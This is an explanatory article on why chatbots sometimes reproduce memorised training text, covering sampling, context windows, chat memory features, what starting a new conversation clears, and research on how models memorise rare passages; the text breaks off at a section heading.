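# Why chatbots reproduce memorised training text, and what starting a new conversation changes

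## How a chatbot writes, what it can memorise, and what a reset clears

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of human writing, much of it from the web, to predict which text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Many of their sentences are new, but their replies occasionally repeat a passage from the training text, word for word or nearly so, and a few of these passages are rare, private or disturbing. Starting a new conversation removes some of the possible causes of such a reply but not others.

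### Tokens, probabilities and chance

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on memorisation for lawyers, gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably rank "time" highest after "once upon a". A separate procedure then picks one token and adds it to the end of the text. The extended text goes back into the model for the next prediction, and this repeats for each token, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

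Engineers call the picking step sampling. The simplest method, greedy sampling, always picks the most probable token, so the same input gives the same output. Most other methods draw a token at random, with more probable tokens having a higher chance, which is why a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The model first gives each token *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities after dividing them by the temperature *T*:

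p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

Suppose the model has only two possible next words, and at a temperature of 1 it gives "time" a 90% chance and "midnight" 10%. (A real vocabulary has many thousands of entries.) At a temperature of 0.5, the chances become about 99% and 1%, and at a temperature of 2, they become 75% and 25%. As the temperature approaches zero, the draw approaches greedy sampling, which always picks the most likely word.

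A model can reproduce training text without keeping a file of sentences. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one node of the network influences another. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, describe the weights as a store of statistical relationships, in a format quite unlike a database. Sometimes those relationships are so strong that, at each step, the most likely next token is the next token of one particular document, and the model writes that document out.

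### Base models and chat models

The first big stage of training produces a base model, which can only continue a text the way its training data might. If you give it a quiz question, it may answer, or it may write more quiz questions, because many web pages contain lists of them. Companies then turn the base model into a chat model by training it further, on example conversations and on people's judgments of its replies, until it answers as an assistant would.

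This further training adjusts the base model's existing weights, so text memorised in the first stage can remain. Software lays out the conversation as one long text, with markers that show who wrote each part, and the model, as before, predicts what comes next, this time in the assistant's part.

Cooper and Grimmelmann also distinguish the model from the system around it. ChatGPT is a system. It has an interface and tools, and it can have filters that screen the user's message or the reply. A filter might compare a finished reply with a database of copyrighted works and block the reply if it matches. So a passage that never appears in a chatbot's answers may still be in the model's weights.

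### What the model rereads at every turn

The model writes its reply using only its weights and the context. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* lists what counts towards the context: the hidden instructions (the "system prompt"), every message so far from both sides, any documents and images, the definitions of the tools the model can use, the results those tools return, and the reply in progress. On the newest Claude models, the context can be up to a million tokens long.

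The model itself keeps nothing between turns. OpenAI tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless", so either the developer's software or OpenAI's servers must supply the earlier turns again each time. Either way, OpenAI charges for the earlier tokens again as input.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to name a river in France, and it answers the Loire. The user then types "How long is it?" The model receives the hidden instructions, the first question, its own answer, and then the new question. Without the earlier text, the input wouldn't show what "it" refers to. If the user then asks which towns the river passes, the model receives the whole conversation again, including its own replies, so anything odd in its second answer is part of the input for the third.

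Anthropic notes that chat apps can drop the oldest text when the context fills up. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a feature that lets developers have the earlier part of a very long conversation replaced with a summary. In either case, the model may be working from less text than the user sees on screen.

The chatbot may also be working from a longer text than the user sees. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps put hidden instructions at the start of every conversation, but for current models the company publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. In Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the published instructions for one recent model forbid Claude to reproduce song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles, except for songs and poems first published before 1929. Once Claude has refused such a request,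 it must also refuse reworded versions for the rest of that conversation. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, pointed out that Anthropic added the rule within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company over lyrics in its training data.

So a chatbot's refusal to recite a song is weak evidence about whether the song is in its weights. The hidden text can also change during a chat, because Anthropic may add a reminder of the instructions to the user's message when a conversation gets long.

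### Three places a copied sentence can come from

When a reply repeats a sentence that someone else wrote, the model may have memorised it during training and reproduced it from its weights, even though the sentence wasn't in the context.

The text may also come from retrieval, where the chatbot searches the web or a set of files while answering, the software puts the results into the context, and the model copies from them. If a chatbot with web search on produces a newspaper paragraph, a reader can't tell from the paragraph alone whether the model had memorised it or copied it from a search result.

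The remaining source is the conversation itself, which includes the user's messages and pasted text, the model's earlier replies, and the hidden instructions. Willison found an example in the instructions for Claude Fable 5.1. They include a sample request for a birthday banner with a very fast blue hedgehog on it, and a sample answer in which Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers "a grinning comet-tailed skateboarding axolotl" instead. When Willison typed in the sample request, Claude's reply matched the sample answer almost word for word, except that the axolotl was now "blazing" across the letters instead of "grinding". A user who had never read the published instructions could easily have mistaken the axolotl for training data.

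A model can also draw on the conversation and its weights together. If a user pastes in the first paragraph of an article and the model continues with the second, it may be reproducing that second paragraph from its weights, prompted by the pasted text.

### Memorisation, regurgitation and extraction

Researchers use "memorisation" as a technical term, as Lemley and Cooper stress, but the word is unfortunate because it suggests a student cramming for an exam. Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct, from the model, a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that specific piece.

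The wording excludes phrases as short and common as "Once upon a time". It also excludes a recognisable style or character. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of an AI-generated picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. Vader is recognisable, but the picture doesn't copy an existing one, since there were none of that event. Similarly, a chatbot can write a horrible paragraph in the style of a web forum without having memorised any particular paragraph from it.

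In their terms, regurgitation happens when a model generates a near-exact copy of a piece of training data, whatever the user wanted. Extraction is the narrower case where the user set out to get the copy and succeeded. Unless a regurgitated passage was in the context, it must already have been in the weights, because memorisation takes place in training. A model can also contain a memorised passage that no user ever sees.

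Researchers who count memorised passages need stricter rules than these three definitions, such as how many tokens must match, but the definitions are enough to sort out a dispute that began in December 2023, when The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI. The Times gave the court examples in which GPT-4 was prompted with the beginning of a Times article and continued with hundreds of words of the original text. The prompts ran from a sentence to several paragraphs. Most of one output, about New York's taxi trade, matched the article, but GPT-4 left out the word "signature" before "yellow cabs", wrote "key initiatives" instead of "priorities", and skipped two sentences that mention Mayor Bill de Blasio.

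OpenAI replied that the newspaper had misused the product, and had either told the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that, with sufficiently contrived measuring and translating, one could read that day's Times off a toothpick. The joke isn't a good argument, because the prompts contained only the openings of articles, and the hundreds of words that followed had to come from somewhere else. OpenAI's point about picking examples is fair as to how often this happens, but a passage that comes out once in many attempts was still in the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann likewise hold that the user's intention decides whether to call the event extraction, but doesn't affect whether the model had memorised the article.

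### What a new conversation clears

A reset, meaning the start of a new conversation, removes the earlier turns from the context, including the user's messages, the chatbot's replies, any text pasted into the chat and any pages fetched for it. If the user now asks "How long is it?", nothing in the context indicates that "it" means the Loire.

A reset leaves the model's weights unchanged, because the old conversation never altered them. Companies may later use conversations to train their models. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI may do so with personal accounts while a setting named "Improve the model for everyone" is on. This training happens separately, and opening a new chat doesn't reverse it. The hidden instructions also return, because the software supplies them at the start of each conversation.

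In 2026, many new chats begin with more than those instructions, because the big chatbots now have a feature called memory. The system keeps notes or old chats and uses them when it answers in a new one. This has little to do with memorisation in the weights. With memory on, ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions and, on some plans, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail.

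Claude saves what it learns about a user as a list of topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. On paid plans it can also search old conversations. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the current arrangement to 25 August, with memory on by default for individual accounts and off for Team and Enterprise accounts.

Gemini has an equivalent called Personal Intelligence, which can draw on past chats, saved instructions and connected Google apps. As of March 2026, Google offered it to adult subscribers in the United States who had opted in. Users can also type in facts for Gemini to keep, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. They can also import a summary that a rival chatbot has written about them, a feature Google promotes in *Make the switch*. Such an import could in principle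 carry a phrase from a conversation with one company's chatbot into the context of another's.

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that deleting a chat may not delete the memories saved from it. Claude's "Reset memory" label can also be confusing, because the button permanently deletes saved memories, which starting a new conversation does not do.

Someone who wants a new chat without this material has to opt out, and the way to do so differs by product. ChatGPT has temporary chats, but these can still use existing memories unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" before the first message. OpenAI may also make limited use of earlier context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. In Claude, the user can pause memory and switch off the search of past chats. An incognito chat keeps the new conversation out of Claude's memory, but that alone doesn't keep existing memory out of the conversation. Gemini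 users can turn Personal Intelligence off for a single chat, and it is on again in the next new chat. If they turn it off partway through, Gemini can still use the earlier part of that chat.

Even a properly clean chat is only a rough test of what caused a strange reply. Suppose a disturbing paragraph appears after forty turns, and the user repeats the last question in a new conversation and gets an ordinary answer. The forty turns may have made the difference. But sampling is partly random, so a second try in the old chat might also have produced an ordinary answer, and the hidden instructions may have differed between the two chats. The ordinary answer also doesn't show that the paragraph is missing from the weights, which both chats share. Whether such a passage came from the training data and whether the conversation brought it out are separate questions that need different evidence.

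## Theory: sampling as a path through human text

Whether a model has memorised a passage and whether it reproduces that passage in a conversation both depend on probabilities. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes these probabilities as a tree. Every possible next token is a branch, every branch splits again at the following token, and sampling picks one path. When a user regenerates a reply, the software goes back to the start of the reply and takes another path.

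In a base model, the sizes of the branches come from human writing. A stock phrase leaves one large branch, while after "She opened the door and" the probability spreads over many tokens. In a memorised passage, the tree hardly branches even though the language would allow many other continuations. When Lemley and Cooper gave the words "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the top token had a very high probability at each step, and the model continued word for word with the first Harry Potter novel.

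Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how wide the tree is. Their "branching factor" is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step:

B = exp(H / N)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the output and *H* is its entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible outputs. If the model had five equally likely choices at every step, *B* would be 5. If every step were a choice between "time" at 90% and "midnight" at 10%, *B* would be about 1.4.

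Yang and colleagues sampled outputs from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on tasks that included news writing, stories and exam questions. The branching factor usually fell as the text went on and rose again when they inserted something unexpected into the context. So some narrowing happens whether or not the text is memorised, and a predictable passage isn't enough to show that the model is copying.

### From one token to a whole passage

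The chain rule of probability gives the chance of a whole passage. It is the product of the chances of its tokens, each calculated with all the earlier tokens in place:

P(x<sub>1</sub> … x<sub>n</sub> | c) = P(x<sub>1</sub> | c) × P(x<sub>2</sub> | c, x<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(x<sub>n</sub> | c, x<sub>1</sub> … x<sub>n−1</sub>)

The letter *c* stands for the context before the passage starts, and the *x*'s are the tokens of the passage.

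If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, the chance of getting the whole passage is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.6. At 0.9 per token, the chance is about 0.005, or one in 200. At 0.5 per token, it is about 10<sup>−15</sup>, or one in a quadrillion. Small differences per token compound over 50 steps, so going from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the passage more than a hundred times less likely.

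Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models the start of a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* and calculated the chance that they would continue it exactly. For Llama 1 30B the chance was about 35%, so the model would need about three tries on average.

They also ran Llama 3.1 on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the model's training data ended. Excluding the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the likeliest 50-token stretch among about 62,000 had a chance of roughly one in 10 quadrillion. That is equivalent to an average of about 0.48 per token, close to the coin-flip case above.

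A memorised passage, once begun, tends to continue because the model gives each correct token a very high probability, and that token then becomes part of the context for the next one. Cooper and colleagues varied the length of the opening from 25 tokens to 800 and found that with longer openings, more passages had above a one-in-a-thousand chance of exact completion. But some stretches of the same books stayed below that threshold even after 800 tokens of the true text, so a long opening helps only if the passage is already stored in the model's weights.

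### Entering a passage and finishing it

All of these calculations start with the passage already under way. In ordinary use, the reply first has to arrive at the passage's opening words, and for a rare text that may be very unlikely. The expected number of appearances is therefore a product of three things:

appearances = conversations × chance of entering × chance of finishing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the opening of some rare passage, and that the model then has a 0.6 chance of completing it. The passage would appear about 600 times in a billion conversations, and a few screenshots would be enough to make it well known. Yet someone who started a new chat every day for eighty years would have less than a 2% chance of seeing it.

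With the same entry chance but a finishing chance of 0.005, the passage appears about five times in the billion conversations. With a finishing chance of 10<sup>−15</sup>, it effectively never appears, although just as many replies start on its opening words. A large number of users can make up for a low entry chance, but not for a finishing chance that small.

A model can memorise a passage that sampling would almost never produce. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities of passages from books in the training data with those of similar text that the model couldn't have memorised. For Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token passage could count as memorised at probabilities as low as 10<sup>−27</sup> to 10<sup>−21</sup>, because so little of the comparison text had a higher probability. At 10<sup>−21</sup>, a quadrillion attempts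 from the right opening would have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing the passage once.

The entry chance in the example is also an average, and individual conversations could differ greatly from it. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 resembles the source of the passage so closely that its entry chance is 1%, and the rest have an entry chance of zero. The average is still one in a million and the passage still appears about 600 times, but only in that group of conversations. A user in the group has a 0.6% chance of seeing the passage, which isn't especially rare.

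### The context as evidence about the document

Resemblance matters so much because, during training, the model has to predict the next token of a recipe, a court judgment or a horror story without a label identifying the type of document. The earlier text is the only clue, so the model's predictions come to depend on what kind of document that text suggests.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put this into mathematics. They wanted to explain why a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its context. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the most probability on "Polish". Their explanation is that each training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a short biography, where the nationality follows the name. The prediction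 is then an average over the possible concepts, which gives more weight to those that fit the context:

P(output | context) = Σ<sub>concepts</sub> P(output | concept, context) × P(concept | context)

(They write an integral where this has a sum, but the idea is the same.)

Suppose a text so far looks like a cookery blog, and the model predicts the next words as if there were a 99% chance that it is one and a 1% chance that it is a horror story set in a kitchen. Then comes a sentence that is 50 times as likely in the horror story. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a horror story go from 1 to 99 to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. After another such sentence, it is about 96%. If a memorised passage could only follow in a horror story, the chance that the model starts to reproduce it has risen nearly a hundredfold in two sentences, with no change to the model's weights.

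Xie and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, the predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples grows, provided each example carries enough information about the concept. The condition matters because the examples join awkwardly. A biography doesn't normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

They then trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Extra examples didn't help when the training data contained only one concept, and the networks failed when the examples came from concepts absent from the training data.

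These experiments support the idea that the context selects among things the model has already learned. They are weaker evidence that a large chatbot does exact Bayesian arithmetic. Even in the artificial setting, reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40%, which wouldn't happen if the network treated them as interchangeable evidence. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply starting assumptions for statistical models, cites evidence that real language models break another rule of Bayesian learning. The rule is that a forecast shouldn't drift, on average, when the forecaster adds data drawn from the forecast itself. So Bayes' rule is a better guide to the direction in which context shifts the predictions than to the size of the shift.

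### Simulators and role play

Two less mathematical accounts describe the same dependence on context. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed calling such a model a simulator. In this view, the model continues whatever sort of text it receives, much as the laws of physics carry any starting situation forward, and the characters in the text are separate from the model. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells one of Janus's examples, in which a user asked a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The model's weights were the same both times, but a smart answer was the more likely continuation of the second prompt.

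Shanahan and colleagues build on this idea by comparing the chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre. The hidden instructions describe a part, and the conversation then extends or overwrites that description, so a user can steer the chatbot into a very different part without meaning to. The material for these parts comes from the novels, screenplays, interviews and news stories in the training data. For example, a chatbot that starts to sound like a jilted lover can draw on the many love triangles in those texts.

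Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. The chatbot agrees to "think of" an object, the user asks yes-or-no questions, and at the end the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object which fits equally well. No object was fixed at the start. (A chatbot that wrote its choice in hidden notes first would be an exception, as Shanahan and colleagues point out.)

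Similarly, a common first sentence of a document leaves thousands of possible continuations, and more distinctive words narrow the choice. But a model can narrow the choice to one kind of text, or even one book, without being able to recite it. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few sentences of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that was in its training data. The model continued with "My name is James Stark. Friends call me Sandman Slim." Neither name was in the prompt, so the model had in effect identified the book. The rest of the continuation was new prose in a similar hard-boiled voice, and openings of other lengths didn't produce near-verbatim text either.

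This is the main reason for caution in interpreting disturbing replies. A menacing speech from a chatbot might be a memorised passage, but on the role-play account, a model can also produce one without having memorised it, if the context suggests a menacing speaker and the training data contains many of them. Shanahan and colleagues add that such a reply doesn't reveal the model's true voice, because they think a base model doesn't have one.

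### Why a model would fit rare text at all

The explanation so far depends on some rare passages being stored in the weights. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that a model that learns only general patterns and ignores rare passages can be less accurate, even at predicting new text.

Feldman's argument is about classifiers, which are programs that label items. A classifier might learn to label photographs from a collection with thousands of pictures of common birds and a single picture of an unusual one. Learning the label for that single picture will help if the species occasionally appears in new photographs, but it is useless if the picture is an oddity that will never recur. Nobody can tell which is the case from one example, so a classifier has to fit the useless rare examples to benefit from the useful ones.

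Whether this matters depends on how much of the data belongs to rare kinds. In a long-tailed distribution, a few kinds are very common and many are individually rare, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share. Feldman works through an example with 50,000 kinds of item, where the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*, and a training set of 50,000 items. About 17% of the items in the training set are the only one of their kind. A classifier that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible rate, which is about 15% in this example.

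Feldman also gives an exact meaning to memorising a label. Train the classifier many times with the example and many times without it, and compare how often it gives the example the recorded label:

memorisation = P(recorded label | trained with the example) − P(recorded label | trained without it)

If the difference is large, the classifier could not have worked out the label from the rest of the data.

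There is some practical evidence that limiting memorisation lowers accuracy. Certain privacy methods limit how much any single example can affect training, and Feldman cites a comparison on images of house numbers in which accuracy was 92.8% without such a method and 82.7% with it. These methods also add random noise to training, so the failure to learn rare examples may not account for the whole gap.

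Feldman's theorem is about labels, and it doesn't show that a language model needs to be able to recite paragraphs. For a language model, the nearest thing to a label is the next token. Some tokens can only be learned from one place, such as the year of birth of an obscure engraver. Learning that year is useful if someone asks about the engraver, but it requires only one token to be likely in one setting, whereas reciting the paragraph around it requires all 50 tokens to be likely in order. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also says it is unclear how far results like Feldman's extend to more typical datasets.

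The long-tail argument gives a reason to expect training to retain some rare material. It is not enough to predict which rare passages a model can recite, because that also depends on factors such as duplication and model size.

### New sentences, splices and chat training

Chatbots write new sentences all the time, so generation can't be limited to paths that people have already written. With just two reasonable choices at each token, there are about a quadrillion possible passages of 50 tokens, while the training data of a large model contains trillions of tokens. Most paths through the tree must therefore be ones that nobody has written.

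"A path through human text" is accurate only if it means a path whose probabilities come from many texts at once. Memorising may even help a model invent. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument by suggesting that a model that has memorised rare items can combine them in new ways.

In the same picture, a reply can splice sources together. Many documents quote the same line, so their paths run together for a while and then separate. Cooper and colleagues found an example when they tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The model could complete four short stretches of the book, including words from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. It had presumably learned these famous passages elsewhere. A reply could reach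 the Bible verse through one book and then continue with text from another, producing a copied passage that doesn't appear as a whole in either book.

Copies also often contain small errors. If each token has a 0.99 chance of being copied correctly, the chance of copying 300 tokens without an error is only about 5%, so even a strongly memorised text will usually contain an error somewhere if the software samples it. The model can still continue the copy after an error, as GPT-4 did in the taxi article from the New York Times case when it dropped the word "signature" and carried on with the rest. When Llama 3.1 70B generated the whole of the first Harry Potter book, the result matched the reference copy at 99.2%, and most of the differences were formatting or American wordings in place of British ones. Applying the chain rule to one exact wording leaves out these slightly different paths.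 The chance of a near-verbatim copy is the sum of the chances of all such paths, and it can be much higher than the chance of a perfect copy.

Chat training complicates the picture more seriously because it changes the tree. Yang and colleagues found that chat models had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. At the very start of a reply, the drop could be tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. Chat training often leaves very few likely ways for a reply to begin, and this narrowing is unrelated to memorising a document. It also makes the frequency of a kind of text on the web a poor guide to how often a chatbot will produce it.

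But there is some evidence that the old paths are still there. When Yang and colleagues gave base models a short opening in the style of a chat reply, the models' branching factor fell quickly too. They suggest that chat training mostly steers the model towards stock openings such as "Sure", which lead to narrow paths the base model already had. This is a hypothesis, and the experiment measures how predictable the text is, not what happens to any particular memorised passage. If the hypothesis is right, chat training would make a reply less likely to enter most memorised passages, but would have less effect on its chance of finishing one it had entered.

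### What the picture still predicts

The safest prediction is that a long exact match with a training document means the model either memorised the text or copied it from the context. This holds for both base and chat models because it relies only on multiplying probabilities, and the product of 50 ordinary token probabilities is tiny. It fails for short matches, because ten tokens in a row can be predictable without being memorised. Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that, on Wikipedia text, the open model OLMo 2 32B completed 10-token endings outside its training data about 24% as often as endings inside it.

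The theory also predicts that a chatbot will reproduce a memorised passage more often in conversations that resemble the passage's source, and that starting a new conversation will usually make this less likely. Pasting the passage's opening words into the new chat removes most of that benefit. The prediction is less certain for chatbots than for base models, because chat training and the hidden instructions push every conversation towards the same polite assistant.

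A reply that merely sounds like a certain forum, author or film villain is poor evidence that anyone wrote those words, as the *Sandman Slim* test showed.

The theory also puts almost no limits on the entry chance. The one-in-a-million figure was invented, and Lemley and Cooper describe the frequency of unintended regurgitation as poorly understood and seldom studied. If the true chance for some passage were one in a trillion, a billion conversations would probably not produce it even once.

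## Training experiments: which passages a model memorises

Companies rarely publish the training text of their commercial chatbots, so it is hard to study which passages those chatbots memorise. Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained themselves and from open models with public training text.

### Planted secrets

Researchers can test what a model memorises by planting a secret in the training text and looking for it in the trained model. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on the combined text. The digits were random, so the model could only have learned them from that sentence.

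They then calculated how probable the model found the same sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, and ranked the numbers. The rank of the planted number gives a score called exposure:

exposure = log<sub>2</sub>(number of possible secrets) − log<sub>2</sub>(rank of the planted secret)

The planted number ranked first on the list, so its exposure was log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000,000) − log<sub>2</sub>(1), or about 30, the highest possible score. If it had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 20. A number that wasn't in the training data typically scores about 1, because it ranks near the middle of the list.

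Users may never see a secret with high exposure, because the model may be unlikely to produce its first digits. After "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, but the secret began with 2, so greedy sampling would have produced a different number. When Carlini and colleagues planted a social security number instead, the model completed it once they supplied the first few digits.

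One copy of the number was enough for the top rank, but the network trained on that copy many times. In a run on a tenth of the news text, exposure was 3 after one pass (the top 1/8 of the list) and 8 after three passes (the top 1/256). Large language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests endings for sentences in emails, was a more realistic test because its training data contained billions of word sequences. The rarest secrets planted in that data had negligible exposure, and 10,000 copies raised it only to about 10, too little to recover the secret.

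Carlini and colleagues also trained small models on emails from employees of the collapsed energy company Enron, and recovered three of the ten real credit card and social security numbers they looked for.

A more recent experiment shows that memorisation depends heavily on how the secret appears in the training data. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models, meaning they trained existing models further on a smaller dataset. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, learned to sort messages from bank customers, and some of the replies it trained on included a made-up four-digit code. When the customer's message had "[redacted]" in place of the code, the model could produce the code only by memorising it, and the median exposure reached the maximum of about 13 within 16 repetitions.

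When the message contained the code, the model learned to copy it from the message instead of memorising it. Even after 64 repetitions, the median exposure was below 1.2 when the researchers hid the code. So a model can produce a text correctly many times in training without memorising it, if the context always contains that text.

### Model size, repetition and the length of the opening

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, published by Carlini and co-authors in 2022, became the standard reference on what makes memorisation more likely. It reported that larger models complete more of their training text, and that models also complete more when the passage occurs more often in the training data or when the tester supplies a longer opening. Later experiments, including Cooper and colleagues' test of longer openings, have mostly confirmed these three findings.

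In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned five Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (weights), on the same data. A tenfold increase in model size multiplied the share of passages memorised by about 2.5 for chatbot conversations, 2.7 for computer code and 6.8 for general web text. These estimates are uncertain because they are based on only five models, and the true factor for code could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.2. The largest model also memorised 93 to 95% of the passages that the smallest did, so a bigger model seems to memorise most of what a smaller one does, along with many other passages.

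Repeating a passage makes a model much more likely to memorise it, but the number of copies needed varies between experiments. In one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, the median exposure was 3.4 when every planted secret appeared four times. When the training data also contained secrets that were repeated more often, the median for those appearing four times reached the maximum. Perhaps the model learns from the more frequent secrets that this kind of text ends in a code to memorise.

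### When memorisation happens

The Pythia models are useful for studying training because their makers published the training text and many intermediate versions of each model. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) followed 128 passages through the training of each model it studied. The finished model had memorised 64 of them, meaning that it could continue the first 32 tokens with exactly the right next 32. Of these 64, half occurred more than five times in the training text and half occurred five times or fewer. The other 64 passages matched them in frequency, but the model hadn't memorised them.

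The Pythia model with 1 billion parameters began to predict often-repeated memorised passages better than non-memorised ones after 256 training steps, and rare memorised passages after about 1,000. Both points come within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, almost double the share for the others. Its grasp of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time, so it was memorising passages while it was still learning the language.

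Carlini and colleagues had seen something similar in their small network, where exposure peaked when the network was best at predicting new text and didn't rise with further training. This is evidence against the common idea that memorisation only happens when someone trains a model for too long.

To explain why some passages stick, Eichin and colleagues split up the effect of each training step on a passage's loss. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it is low when the model gives the correct tokens high probabilities. For each part of a training step:

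change in loss = − sensitivity × size of the update × alignment

Sensitivity is how strongly the passage's loss reacts to changes in the weights. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the weights move in a direction that lowers the loss, which helps the model predict the passage, and negative when they move in a direction that raises it.

The groups differed most in alignment. When the model trained on a passage, the alignment with that same passage was 0.3 to 0.4 for often-repeated memorised passages, about 0.25 for rare memorised ones, and about 0.18 for passages it never memorised. Training on everything else tended to damage the model's memory of the often-repeated passages but had little effect, on average, on its memory of the rare ones.

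Eichin and colleagues conclude that some passages need many copies to be memorised because other text keeps overwriting them, while a few rare passages occupy a part of the network that other text hardly disturbs. This is plausible, but the rare passages that the model failed to memorise were just as undisturbed, so the stronger effect of each exposure must also matter. The analysis also used simulated training steps that left out part of the real training procedure, and the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

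Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that models give slightly higher probabilities to text that appeared later in training. The effect is tiny for any one passage, but by combining many passages they could identify the base model of nearly all of the more than 40 fine-tuned models they tested.

Whether a model better memorises passages it sees later in training can depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues placed eight copies of each secret in the first, middle or last fifth of the fine-tuning. With a constant learning rate, the median exposures were 3.7, 8.7 and 13.3. With a learning rate that shrank over time, as is common in practice, they were 8.8, 8.2 and 1.3, because the last copies hardly changed the weights.

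### How much a model can store

Even a very large model can memorise only a small part of its training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training small models on random tokens. Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so the models could improve only by memorising them.

They measured storage in bits. If a model gives a token probability *p*, the token takes −log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) bits to encode using the model's predictions. Each random sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so without memorisation each token takes 11 bits and the sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives every correct token a 50% chance, the sequence takes only 64 bits, and the model must be storing the other 640.

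As Morris and colleagues added sequences, the total number of stored bits rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

The models in this test had at most 20 million parameters. If the same figure held for a model with 8 billion, the limit would be about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about one five-hundredth of a bit per token. If storing a token of ordinary prose took 3 bits (an invented but reasonable number), the model could hold less than a thousandth of its training text, even if it learned nothing else.

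Other methods give different limits. *Physics of Language Models*, a series of experiments with invented facts, found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 by having models memorise random labels. The limit therefore depends on the task and the training, but all three figures are far too low for a model to store all its training text.

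Morris and colleagues then switched to real web text and removed every duplicate. Models trained on very small collections could complete all the passages from a 32-token opening. As the collection grew, the share fell until it was almost the same as for text the model had never seen, so the few correct completions that remained were ones any good model could have guessed. The models were again fairly small, but the result suggests that an average passage that occurs only once in a huge collection isn't memorised verbatim. The passages that large models do recite must be unusual in some way, and the most obvious way is that they appear more than once in the training data.

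### Near-duplicates add up

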